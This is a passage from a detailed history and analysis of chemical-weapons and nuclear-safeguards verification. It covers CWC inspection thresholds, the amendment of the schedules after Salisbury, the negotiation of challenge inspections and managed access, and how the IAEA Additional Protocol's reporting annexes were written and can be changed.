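The treaty's category of "other chemical production facilities" covers plants that make large amounts of almost any organic chemical. It leaves out explosives and pure hydrocarbons, since including hydrocarbons would have brought in oil refineries. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common building blocks of chemical agents. Because the category uses tonnage as a substitute for a plant's ability to make weapons, a small, versatile plant that could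 switch to making an agent may fall below every limit, and a large plant that makes a single product and would be useless for weapons has to report every year.

The Convention's Verification Annex combined the rival ideas for selecting sites. The Secretariat picks sites at random, weighted for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site, and member states may also make proposals "on a basis to be agreed upon". The negotiators left the most contested part of the choice for later, much as the drafters of nuclear safeguards agreements had left strategic points to the subsidiary arrangements.

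The convention caps the number of inspections a state must accept each year at Schedule 3 and other plants combined. The limit is three plus 5% of the state's declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 20 such sites could receive four inspections, so each site would have at most a one-in-five chance of a visit. In a country with 1,000 sites the limit is 20, and the chance falls to one in fifty. The limit stops rising at 340 sites, which favours the countries with the largest industries, whose companies had asked for the burden to be shared more fairly.

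### How a list changes

Chemistry moves faster than treaties, so the drafters made the lists easier to change than the rest of the Convention. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, at which a majority of all member states must vote in favour and none against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a quicker route for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and all changes to the Schedules must use it. The steps are:

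1. A member state sends the text of the change to the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat and passes it to every member state and to the Executive Council.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates the possible consequences for the Convention and circulates the evaluation.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that states adopt or reject it.
4. Member states have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it stands.
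5. If a state objects, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect for every member state 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

A single objection can therefore delay a change but not block it. The Conference tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails, it can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Governments do not have to ratify the result and cannot opt out of it. The drafters excluded a few provisions from this procedure, including the core rules on confidentiality and the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections, so a technical change could not loosen the protections that governments cared about most.

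### The 2019 additions

The lists gained no new chemicals from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until after a 2018 attack in England, according to Chemistry World. On 4 March that year, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and in June a second exposure in nearby Amesbury killed someone. OPCW experts confirmed that the chemical was one of the Novichok group and noted that it was not on any Schedule. Its use was already illegal under the ban by purpose, but the Convention imposed no duty to declare the agent by name or to submit a plant that made it to the Schedule 1 rules.

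Two proposals followed that autumn, 44 days apart. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals that cover the Novichok agents, and Russia proposed its own list. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) record the Conference's decisions on the two proposals.

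| Step | US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended adoption, 14 January 2019 | Considered it, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | One state, within 90 days | One state, within 90 days |
| Revised version | None | September 2019 |
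| Conference decision | Adopted, 27 November 2019 | Revised version adopted, 27 November 2019 |

The Council acted on the joint proposal on the 90th day, the last day the rules allowed. An objection had kept the proposal from going through in mid-April 2019 and taking effect that October. The decision does not name the objector, but the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia initially objected and changed its position after other states accepted its alternative proposal.

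Russia's original proposal did not pass either. Russian officials met with American, Canadian and Dutch officials and the Secretariat over the summer of 2019, and Russia then submitted a modified version that took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's discussion. The published decision does not specify what Russia changed. Some entries on the final Russian list are close to the joint proposal's families, and others belong to a quite different class of nerve agent.

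OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) notes that the Conference adopted both sets of additions by consensus. Consensus was not a formality that week. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that delegates failed to agree on the organisation's budget the same day. The two sets seem to have passed together because each side needed the other's consent for its own additions.

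The joint proposal took 407 days from submission to adoption, and because of the 180-day wait it could not take effect before late May 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack. It took this long even though the rules had worked as the drafters intended and the Council had backed the proposal. A proposal from a government with less support, or for a less notorious chemical, would probably be harder to get adopted.

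The thresholds have lasted too. British guidance from March 2025, UKNA's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), still requires a declaration from any site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year, the same figure as in 1993.

The two 2019 decisions added finished agents to Schedule 1 but no precursors. A company that makes an ingredient for one of the new agents therefore does not have to report it unless the ingredient was already on a list or the plant is large enough to count as one of the convention's "other chemical production facilities."

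## How did "anywhere, anytime" inspection become managed access?

Routine inspectors would find the unlisted nerve agent at the imaginary Ostrey works only by luck. The negotiators designed challenge inspections for cases like this, so the inspections had to reach undeclared places, including military bases. Every government that wanted to inspect others this way therefore had to consider what foreign inspectors might see in its own country.

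### The American offer of 1984

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a complete American draft treaty in Geneva. Under its "open invitation" article, any party could demand an inspection with 48 hours' notice, and the state receiving the demand could not refuse. The idea became known as "anywhere, anytime". Until then the Soviet Union had accepted inspections on request only if the state concerned could refuse them. Critics suspected that the Pentagon had backed such a sweeping offer because it expected Moscow to reject it.

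Bernauer explains that the compulsory inspections in the "anywhere, anytime" offer covered only military and other government facilities, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Another article covered all facilities but allowed refusal. In the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories, nearly everything would have been open to inspectors, while most American chemical plants would not. In April 1986 the United States extended the compulsory inspections to private facilities that supplied a government. The Soviet Union still wanted to include every private plant, as well as those American companies owned abroad.

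A request would also have had to pass a panel of five governments: the United States, the Soviet Union, and one Western, one socialist and one neutral or non-aligned country. Most delegations called the panel discriminatory and pointed out that the non-aligned member would often have the deciding vote and come under heavy pressure. The panel remained in the negotiating text as a footnote until at least 1989.

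### Soviet acceptance, and the question of the last word

In 1986, Britain proposed a compromise that would let a challenged state, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access. Delegations later discussed alternatives such as partial access, photography from outside, or samples taken around the site. The United States did not support the British idea and proposed "managed access" instead. As the negotiators understood the term in 1989, the host could point out equipment, documents or areas that it considered sensitive and irrelevant, and suggest how to handle them. The inspectors would then judge whether the suggestion let them do their job.

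In the second half of 1987 the Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections at all facilities, which went further than the British had asked. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, attributes the agreement on an inspecting organisation mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union rather than to a general wish for compromise in Geneva. The timing fits this explanation, since Moscow also accepted on-site inspections in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

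Once outright refusal was no longer an option, delegations argued about what should happen if the host and the inspectors could not agree on an alternative. Most Western and socialist countries wanted full access in that case. China and India leaned towards letting the inspectors decide. Some non-aligned countries wanted to refer the dispute to the Executive Council, but others feared that the Council would stall or decide on political grounds.

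### Washington's retreat in 1991

Once the Soviet Union accepted the American offer, the United States faced the prospect of foreign inspectors at its own bases. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies pressed hardest for limits. Officials mostly worried that inspectors would learn secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, including at nuclear weapons plants. An inspector looking for nerve agent in an aircraft factory might see the shape of a new bomber, and a wipe from a workbench could reveal the ingredients of a radar-absorbing coating. Companies with secret defence contracts had the same concern, and chemical manufacturers still wanted their trade secrets protected.

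In July 1991 the United States, now under President Bush, joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a text that gave up "anywhere, anytime" inspection. The host could negotiate the boundary of the site and limit what inspectors saw inside it. The term "managed access" remained, but in 1989 it had meant suggestions that inspectors were free to reject, and in the final treaty it meant protections that the host could claim as a right.

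The argument continued after the retreat. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) shows that the committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, at first handled the subject of challenge inspections himself. In June 1992 the committee gave it to the British ambassador, Michael Weston, with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as the main advocates. Twelve developing countries, including China, India, Iran and Mexico, submitted their own text on the article that month.

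China objected in August that the inspections were still too intrusive, came at too short notice and did too little to protect secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Egypt wanted a stronger safeguard against abuse and more power for the Executive Council. The Mexican delegation recalled how hard some governments had found it to accept "even the smallest change" in the article. Von Wagner defended the draft as a balance between giving enough access to deter violators and protecting unrelated security interests, and no delegation blocked it.

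### Practising on sensitive sites

In the late 1980s, Britain began running practice challenge inspections at its own government sites, including highly sensitive military ones. It mainly wanted to find ways to protect military and intelligence secrets while letting inspectors in. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the lessons at a 2002 workshop, and Tucker (2002) published them in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

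Walker's most important finding was that some form of access is possible even in the most sensitive building, provided the host prepares the site carefully first and access is limited. Hosts also learned to admit when they did not know an answer, since a wrong one did more harm than a delay. Being open about ordinary matters made them more credible when they had to refuse access. But when a host seemed too eager to help, the inspectors suspected that it was steering them.

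The inspectors learned to choose their targets early and to look for evidence that would confirm or contradict what the host told them. They followed paper trails through the site, including documents that safety and environmental law already required. Even when they could not see a machine, they could learn something from an unexplained gap in the records. Walker warned them to keep possible evasion in mind and not to spend too much of the visit on their instruments.

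The British government was practising on its own sites, so its exercises could show that a host can admit inspectors without losing its secrets. They were weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a host determined to deceive them. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials by 2002. All of these exercises used teams of about ten people, but a real inspection of a large military or industrial site could need several times as many.

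The negotiators could draw on the trials when they settled the text. Switzerland reported on its second trial inspection in October 1991, and Spain reported on a trial challenge inspection on 5 June 1992, four days before Weston took charge. By then, Weston's own government had been practising inspections for several years. Particular clauses are hard to trace to particular exercises, but the final text depends on the same proposition as the British trials, that a host can cover a secret and still answer the question about chemical weapons.

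### Making a request, and stopping one

Article IX of the Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure. A party may request as many inspections as it likes. The state it names has no right to refuse, and there is no annual limit on how many inspections that state must accept. The Convention encourages governments to seek an explanation from each other first, but they don't have to.

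The requesting government sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The government must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It may also propose an observer to go with the inspectors. The host can reject the observer, but the final report then records the refusal.

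The Council may stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Lawyers call this a "red light" rule, because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes against it. Masahiko Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that an absence or abstention counts in favour of the inspection, since blocking it takes the votes of three quarters of all members. If the Council later finds that a government abused the right to request an inspection, it considers whether that government should pay some of the cost. This is a milder version of a 1987 Soviet proposal to compensate the victims of abusive requests.

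The host gets 12 hours' notice of the site. In 1989 some delegations considered giving less, by naming only the country at first and revealing the site on arrival, so that the host would have less time to clean up.

### One inspection, hour by hour

In Tucker's workshop, 28 specialists from eight countries worked through an invented case. The United States suspects a country called Erehwon of making nerve agents at Chamberlain, a state-owned complex of about 700 acres that produces farm chemicals and light machinery. Erehwon has declared none of the plants there. The American evidence is a doctor's account of a conversation with a worker, an intercepted telephone call about a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

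An American diplomat delivers the request in The Hague at 7.45 a.m. on Monday 1 July 2002. The Council meets at 1 p.m. and has until 7.45 p.m. to act. The United States is a member but may not vote, so opponents need 31 of the other 40 votes to block the inspection. Ten abstentions or absences are enough to let it proceed, and it does.

The Secretariat wants to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to Erehwon each have only ten seats a day, so the last ten inspectors will land a day late. The organisation also has no separate fund for the trip and will have to cut some routine inspections to pay for it.

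We can extend the workshop's timetable using the Convention's time limits. Suppose the first inspectors land at 8 a.m. on Wednesday 3 July and Erehwon takes as long as those limits allow.

| Hours after landing | Clock | Latest moment for |
|---|---|---|
| 12 before | Tuesday 2 July, 8 p.m. | Telling Erehwon that the site is Chamberlain |
| 0 | Wednesday 3 July, 8 a.m. | Inspectors land |
| 12 | Wednesday 3 July, 8 p.m. | Erehwon starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
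| 24 | Thursday 4 July, 8 a.m. | Erehwon accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | Thursday 4 July, 8 p.m. | Inspectors reach the perimeter and can watch the exits themselves |
| 108 | Sunday 7 July, 8 p.m. | Inspectors go inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | Thursday 11 July, 8 a.m. | The inspection ends, unless Erehwon agrees to more time |

The perimeter is the boundary the United States has drawn around the suspected site. If Erehwon dislikes it, it must propose an alternative that contains the whole of the original, so it cannot leave out any building, and that normally runs close to it. Proposing an alternative gains Erehwon time, because the two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours after the inspectors arrive. If they still disagree, Erehwon's line becomes the final perimeter, but the inspectors must have access within the American one no later than 108 hours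 after they arrive.

During the argument, inspectors may photograph and log traffic at the exits, and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also examine departing vehicles, but not private cars or people on foot. The shielding rules that apply inside also apply to these examinations.

The two days before the inspectors arrive at the perimeter are harder to monitor. For the first 24 hours after Erehwon learns the location, it has no duty to record what leaves. For the next 24 hours it does its own recording, which Asada calls meaningless if the host is trying to hide a breach. American satellites might show lorries leaving, but probably not what is in them.

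Once the team is inside, its 84 hours run continuously, day and night. If the 30 inspectors work in three shifts, ten are on duty at a time, and some of them have to watch the exits.

### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

The extent of access inside the perimeter is a matter for negotiation. Part X lists measures that the host may take to protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. It can:

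- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- restrict laboratory analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the Schedules and their breakdown products
- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

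Covering a radar screen barely hinders inspectors, but limiting how many buildings they may enter can hinder them more. Suppose Chamberlain has 40 buildings and the inspectors may choose ten. If the illegal work occupies one building and they have no idea which, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If it occupies two, they have a 44% chance of choosing at least one. The infrared images and purchasing records should improve those odds, which is one reason Walker's advice about paper trails matters.

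Less obviously, restricting the analysis can undermine one purpose of a challenge inspection, which is to catch chemicals that are not on the lists. An instrument set to report only listed chemicals would not identify the new agent at Ostrey, even in a sample from the reactor that made it. Inspectors would have to rely on other signs, such as protective equipment or purchases that did not fit the plant's declared business.

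In return for these protections, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected breach. If it gives less than full access to a place, an activity or a record, it must also make every reasonable effort to offer another way of resolving the concern. Chamberlain's managers might refuse to let inspectors walk around a machine that makes parts for a secret missile. They could instead lift one corner of the cover, let an inspector look into the room from the doorway, or show that the building has no chemical supply pipes.

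The host must make an effort, but the text does not require it to satisfy the inspectors. Their main sanction is the report, which must contain their findings and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. The Council then reviews it, with the requesting and inspected governments taking part. A host can therefore refuse access to part of a site, but it has to expect the inspectors to report the refusal.

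### How national law narrowed the right

Part X requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property, searches and seizures. A government normally cannot cite its constitution to justify breaking a treaty, but this treaty explicitly allows for constitutional limits, so a state that cannot get a court's permission in time has not necessarily violated it. A state may not use the clause to conceal a violation, but Asada considers it an open question how well that prohibition would work in practice.

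The effect depends on each country's law. In Japan, a site owner who refuses inspectors faces a fine, which does not by itself get the inspectors in. The United States went further when the Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. One condition requires inspectors to have a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site owner withholds consent, and a warrant requires evidence amounting to probable cause. A foreign government might have enough information to satisfy the Executive Council but be unwilling to show it to an American judge.

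Another condition prohibits sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, although the Convention allows analysis outside the inspected country. Some senators wanted stricter terms, but the Senate struck out a proposed condition that would have tied approval to the ability to detect a militarily significant violation. That condition used one ton of chemical as the benchmark, though terrorists had already killed people with far less.

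The implementing act of 1998 repeated the ban on exporting samples. It also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security interests, a power that the Convention does not recognise. The constitutional clause does not cover this power, which rests on a judgement about security and not on anyone's right against a search. Asada concludes that the United States would break the Convention if a president used this power. The United States had itself proposed inspection without a right of refusal in 1984.

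The Convention also does not guarantee inspectors access to a party's military bases in countries that have not joined, because the host country can keep inspectors out. The party must take all necessary measures to secure access, but it has met its obligation if it can show that it took them and failed. This gap has shrunk as more countries have joined.

### Did the limits gut the inspection?

One argument against managed access is that it gives a host time to hide evidence. Up to five days can pass between the host learning which site the inspectors want and letting them in, and for the first two it is effectively unobserved. It can then shield equipment, limit access to buildings and narrow the chemical analysis. A cheating host can use all these rights just as an honest one can. If the inspectors find nothing, the public may take that as proof of innocence, and other governments may find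 it harder to act on their own evidence. No state had requested a challenge inspection when Asada wrote, so the procedure had never been tested against a host that was cheating.

Defenders can point out that chemical weapons production is hard to clean up. Asada cites arms control experts who believed that modern instruments could find traces of agent in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, the five days matter less than whether the inspectors can reach the vessel. A host that keeps them away from every reactor will then have trouble explaining why. The samples from outside the fence also help, because a plant that has made agent has probably released something.

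This reply is much stronger for production than for storage. Sealed shells leave little residue, and a few lorries could remove them before the inspectors reach the gate. A small laboratory making a few kilograms would fall in between, since it could be dismantled quickly but might still leave traces. An inspection under Part X probably has its best chance of finding a violation at a working factory of the kind a state would need for a large arsenal.

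The political argument for the limits is easier to support. In 1991 the United States would no longer accept its own original proposal, and it's hard to see the Senate approving a treaty that let foreign inspectors into intelligence sites without protections. China and Egypt thought even the weakened version went too far. Access without these limits might have caught more cheating, but the governments with the most to inspect would probably have stayed outside the treaty. The 1997 Additional Protocol also adopted managed access for nuclear sites.

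Agreement did not require every limit in the final text, however. Inspectors could have taken over the exits sooner without seeing anything secret inside the fence. The treaty could also have required a host to allow a wider chemical analysis on its own premises, with the inspectors taking away only the answer to an agreed question.

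## Who wrote the Additional Protocol's reporting lists, and who may change them?

The Additional Protocol widened what a state has to report, which gave inspectors more places to ask about. For work that involves no nuclear material, much of this reporting depends on two lists at the end of the protocol. Annex I names 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and a state must describe every location where any of them takes place. Annex II names equipment and materials, and a state must report each export of them. The two lists address reporting gaps that Iraq had used to make and import centrifuge parts.

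Countries that sold nuclear equipment wrote the list in Annex II for their own purposes, long before anyone proposed the protocol. The IAEA's staff drafted Annex I, but the final version is based on a replacement that Canada proposed after informal talks with other governments. The IAEA's Board of Governors can change either list for every state with a protocol at once, but it has apparently never done so.

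### The exporters' list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply any state without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing plutonium or enriched uranium, unless safeguards will apply to the material. It does not name the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries, led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, began working out a list, which they published in 1974. It became known as the trigger list because the sale of a listed item triggers the demand for safeguards.

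The Soviet Union negotiated from outside the group. In early 1973 its diplomats gave the Americans a Soviet list of items and proposed additions to the committee's list, according to an archive's description of a British government file, *Implementation of Article III of the non-proliferation treaty* (1973).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body of exporters, published its guidelines in 1978. Goodman and Stern explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that the group's trigger list is slightly broader because it includes equipment for processing natural uranium. Goodman works at the US State Department and Stern at an American national laboratory, so both write from one of the leading exporting countries.

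The IAEA's staff wanted similar information after the discoveries in Iraq. In February 1992 they proposed that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements report their stocks, production, imports and exports of sensitive equipment, and that the agency verify the reports. Russia supported the proposal and Japan opposed it. The United States and Canada objected to reporting production. Within a few months the staff had dropped stocks, production and verification from the proposal, leaving only reports of imports and exports. Developed countries generally supported this version, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted more time to study it.

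In February 1993 the Board agreed on a voluntary reporting scheme that used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, none of the Group of 77 states took part in the suppliers' body, and they asked for four clarifications, which the chairman put into his summing-up:

- reporting was voluntary
- the scheme did not provide for verification
- using the list implied no approval of the suppliers' group or its work
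- changes to the list would count only once the Board had approved them

The Board described the choice of list as "a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". It approved two updates, in 1994 and 1996.

### From convenience to obligation

Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997, hardly discussed which items belonged in Annex II, and no government proposed a different list. Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA safeguards official, said he could not imagine a list that more experts had examined in greater detail. Reinhard Loosch of Germany was sure that the Board would not want anyone to spend years going over it again.

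Two of the four assurances of 1993, however, no longer held under the protocol. A state may choose not to join, but a state with a protocol must report its exports of listed items, and the IAEA may seek access to places that received those items if the reports raise questions. The developing countries kept the Board's control over changes to the lists, and their disclaimer about the suppliers' group remains in the Board's records.

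The committee argued about what states should report for each item. The staff's drafts relied mainly on export licences, and China pointed out that a licence does not prove that anything was shipped. Egypt, Germany, Spain and Switzerland did not want to report imports at all, while Austria wanted importing countries to say where and how they would use each item. Under the compromise, the exporting state reports the item, the quantity, the date and the place of intended use, and the importing state confirms delivery if the IAEA asks.

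In January 1997 Belgium tried to limit the reports to goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The United States objected that this test would depend on what the exporting country believed, and preferred technical specifications. Nearly all the items taken from the trigger list already met Belgium's test, but the committee kept the phrase out of the annex's title. Mayhew points out in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the Board could therefore add equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses.

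### Sixteen activities, then fifteen

The IAEA's staff drew up the list in Annex I because they had no existing list to use. The draft sent to the Board in May 1996 named 16 kinds of manufacture, assembly or maintenance, and the final list has 15.

| Purpose | Staff's list, May 1996 | Final list, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Centrifuge rotor tubes and centrifuges; diffusion barriers; laser systems; electromagnetic separators; columns and extraction equipment; separation nozzles and vortex tubes; plasma systems | The same seven |
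| Running reactors and handling their fuel | Zirconium tubes; control rods; graphite; heavy water and deuterium; flasks for irradiated fuel | The same five |
| Reprocessing used fuel | None | Specialised tanks and vessels; fuel-chopping machines; hot cells (shielded rooms for radioactive work) |
| Materials with other uses | Beryllium; boron-10; enriched lithium; tritium | None |

Governments used the summer and autumn of 1996 mainly to narrow the staff's list. Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain wanted to remove maintenance of sensitive machines. The staff replied that a state using such a machine needed someone to maintain it, even if the state neither made nor assembled it. The committee removed maintenance anyway, because it thought a state would rarely, if ever, do only maintenance at a place it did not already have to report. Algeria wanted electromagnetic separators to count only if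 they worked and could produce significant quantities in a year, which would have exempted small experimental machines. The chairman instead chose an Austrian proposal that set a minimum size.

Some proposals would have made the list longer. The staff had left out the separation of plutonium from used fuel, even though Iraq had done this in secret. Austria proposed adding fuel-chopping machines, and the United States proposed adding hot cells. The United States also wanted to cover equipment built to separate other elements if a state could adapt it to uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every technology that someone might adapt.

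In January 1997 Canada presented a replacement list of 15 activities. It said the list came out of informal consultations meant to address various states' concerns, and that those consulted generally supported it. Rosenthal and colleagues do not name these states. The committee adopted the list with minor changes. The list mostly referred to Annex II for definitions, so Annex I also came to depend on the exporters' wording.

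One of these changes concerned heavy water, which some reactors need. Canada had limited the entry to heavy water "for nuclear reactor use". Australia, Austria, France and Greece objected that a country with such a reactor would have to report its heavy-water plant, while a country with a plant but no reactor could claim the water had no nuclear purpose and report nothing. The second country would be more worrying. Germany, Mexico, Sweden and the United States wanted to keep the phrase.

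The committee deleted them, but the Annex II definition that the entry refers to still mentions reactor use. Australia put on record that the IAEA would want information about heavy water made for any purpose, and the United States and Britain agreed. Germany replied that it was sometimes helpful, in seeking consensus, "not to be very explicit on points of detail". Anyone applying the entry today can find support for either reading.

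### Tritium, beryllium and boron-10

The chairman's draft no longer listed enriched lithium after the October meetings. Japan had asked to remove both it and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. Japan argued that these materials were for hydrogen bombs, which nobody can make without first having an atomic bomb, so there would be no need to worry about lithium and tritium if the stronger safeguards prevented atomic bombs.

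Canada's list also left out tritium, beryllium and boron-10, which caused the longest argument about Annex I. Algeria, Australia, Austria and New Zealand wanted to include plants that recover tritium. They replied to Japan that tritium is also used in boosted fission weapons, which they thought a reasonably competent first-time developer could build. Canada, France and Japan insisted on leaving tritium out.

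Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland wanted to list beryllium, which can reflect neutrons back into a reactor. Algeria, Japan, the United States and, at first, the IAEA's staff opposed this because other materials, including water, can do the same.

The staff then argued for all three materials. Rosenthal and colleagues call this a strong case, but *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) quotes a passage from the record that fully supports it only for tritium. In that passage, Hooper divided possible entries into those that must accompany the production of nuclear material and those that merely suggest it. He put beryllium in the second group and said that boron-10 did not necessarily imply anything other than peaceful work, but that the existence of tritium showed there was nuclear material somewhere. By Hooper's test, the committee had a reason to drop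 beryllium and boron-10 and keep tritium.

It dropped all three, and the staff agreed. The chairman said the three did not have enough support and encouraged states to report on them voluntarily. He also reminded the committee that the lists would be easy to amend.

### From production figures to "scale of operations"

The governments also reduced what a state must report about each activity. The May 1996 draft would have required "present annual production and approximate annual production capacity". Brazil considered this sensitive information that a state should be able to withhold. Belgium accepted the reporting of capacity but not of actual production, which companies would be reluctant to reveal. In January 1997 Switzerland proposed replacing the whole requirement with "a general profile" of a country's nuclear industry.

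The United States said the IAEA needed the numbers because a state's declared capacity being far greater than its production could be a sign of undeclared work. Germany answered that rough estimates would be enough to reveal this. The chairman then offered "a description of the scale of operations for each location", and nobody commented further.

The committee never discussed what the phrase meant. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the only agreement was that the data did not have to be precise.

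Suppose the rotor hall at Norvale, an invented factory, could make 10,000 tubes a year but makes 2,000. Under the May 1996 wording, the state would report both figures, and the IAEA could ask why Norvale needs five times the capacity it uses. Under the final wording, the state could probably report a workshop with 30 employees that makes a few thousand tubes a year. The IAEA may ask for clarification and, if the answer leaves a question open, request access to the hall, but it would first have to notice a reason to ask.

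The staff also explained that, because the list uses the word "or", a state that reports manufacturing an item would not have to report assembling it.

### Who approves a change

The staff's early drafts let the Board alone change the lists. Spain and Mexico objected that they were not always members of the Board, and that their parliaments might resent a decision taken without them. They wanted the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, to approve each change. Brazil and Turkey agreed.

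Egypt, the Czech Republic and Syria wanted any change to a state's obligations to require that state's consent. Germany proposed the same in writing, although it told the committee that individual consent would be cumbersome and produce different rules in different countries. Finland proposed an opt-out, under which a change would take effect after 90 days unless a state entered a reservation. This would have been faster than individual consent, but it could also have produced different rules in different countries.

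Belgium proposed the compromise in October 1996. It would not accept a list that the Board alone could change, but it also wanted to avoid an "à la carte" protocol, so it suggested that a committee of experts, open to all member states, advise the Board. Germany preferred this to the Chemical Weapons Convention's method for changing its lists, which it considered very complicated. Spain and Japan still wanted the General Conference to confirm the result, but they did not succeed.

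Under Article 16(b) of the protocol, the Board sets up a working group of experts when someone proposes an amendment. Any member state may send an expert, whether or not it sits on the Board. The Board considers the group's advice and decides under its normal rules, and any change takes effect four months later. According to VCDNP's *Virtual Report Rollout* (2022), Laura Rockwood, formerly of the IAEA's legal office, stressed that such a change applies to all additional protocols in force. States cannot opt out, and their parliaments do not have to ratify the change.

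This gives a Board of 35 members considerable power over other governments. About 180 states have comprehensive agreements under the treaty, and three quarters of them also have a protocol, so a Board decision could change the reporting duties of roughly 135 countries. Some states cannot sit on the Board. According to VCDNP's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), the IAEA's statute requires Board members to belong to a regional group, and 12 member states belonged to none in September 2026. The working group is the only formal part of the process open to them.

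The working group follows the Board's established practice, which Goodman and Stern expect to mean consensus, so one determined government could probably keep the group from making a recommendation. The Board could still act, since it needs the group's advice but does not have to follow it. It does vote on contested matters. In June 2026 it adopted a resolution on Iran's uranium by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). But imposing new duties on more than a hundred countries by such a vote might discourage other states from adopting a protocol.

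### A procedure nobody has used

The staff tried to start a review of the lists in 2006. They told Committee 25, which the Board had created in 2005 to look for ways to strengthen safeguards, that it would be useful to see whether the lists needed changes, and they suggested a working group. Committee 25 met six times over two years and could not agree on any recommendations.

The exporters have kept revising their own list, most recently in 2019. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, count ten entries that the exporters have added since 1997 and that Annex II lacks. Four date from 1997, so the annex was out of date almost as soon as the Board approved it. Another, added in 2000, covers systems for making the uranium compound that electromagnetic separators use. Iraq had worked on electromagnetic enrichment. States must report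 exports of the separators but not of the equipment that prepares their feed.

The most detailed review of possible gaps in the lists is Mayhew's study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The British government funded the study. Mayhew considered 38 technologies and materials that the lists omit or cover poorly, and wrote up 12 as case studies, three for Annex I and nine for Annex II. He chose the cases to illustrate the problem and left it to governments to decide what to add.

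The Annex I cases are tritium extraction, breeding blankets and accelerator-driven systems. A breeding blanket surrounds a reactor core and turns the material in the blanket into new fuel. States do not have to declare blankets for fusion reactors because these contain no nuclear material, although they produce tritium. An accelerator-driven system uses a particle accelerator to keep a nuclear reaction going and could be used to make plutonium. Inspectors can visit any part of a declared nuclear site, but such a system might be elsewhere, and the IAEA would have to know about the system before asking to see it.

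Some problems in Annex II are more mundane. The entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so exporters may report too many pumps or too few. The fuel fabrication entry does not describe the equipment it covers, which may also lead to missed reports. Mayhew suggests experts might also remove entries. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, has become much easier to obtain, and the IAEA may no longer learn much from reports about it.

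Nobody had used Article 16(b) by 2022, and Goodman and Stern wrote in 2023 that nobody had formally proposed an amendment. There is no public sign that this had changed by October 2026. The Board meets in private, so informal discussions may have gone further than is publicly known.

### Reopening the lists

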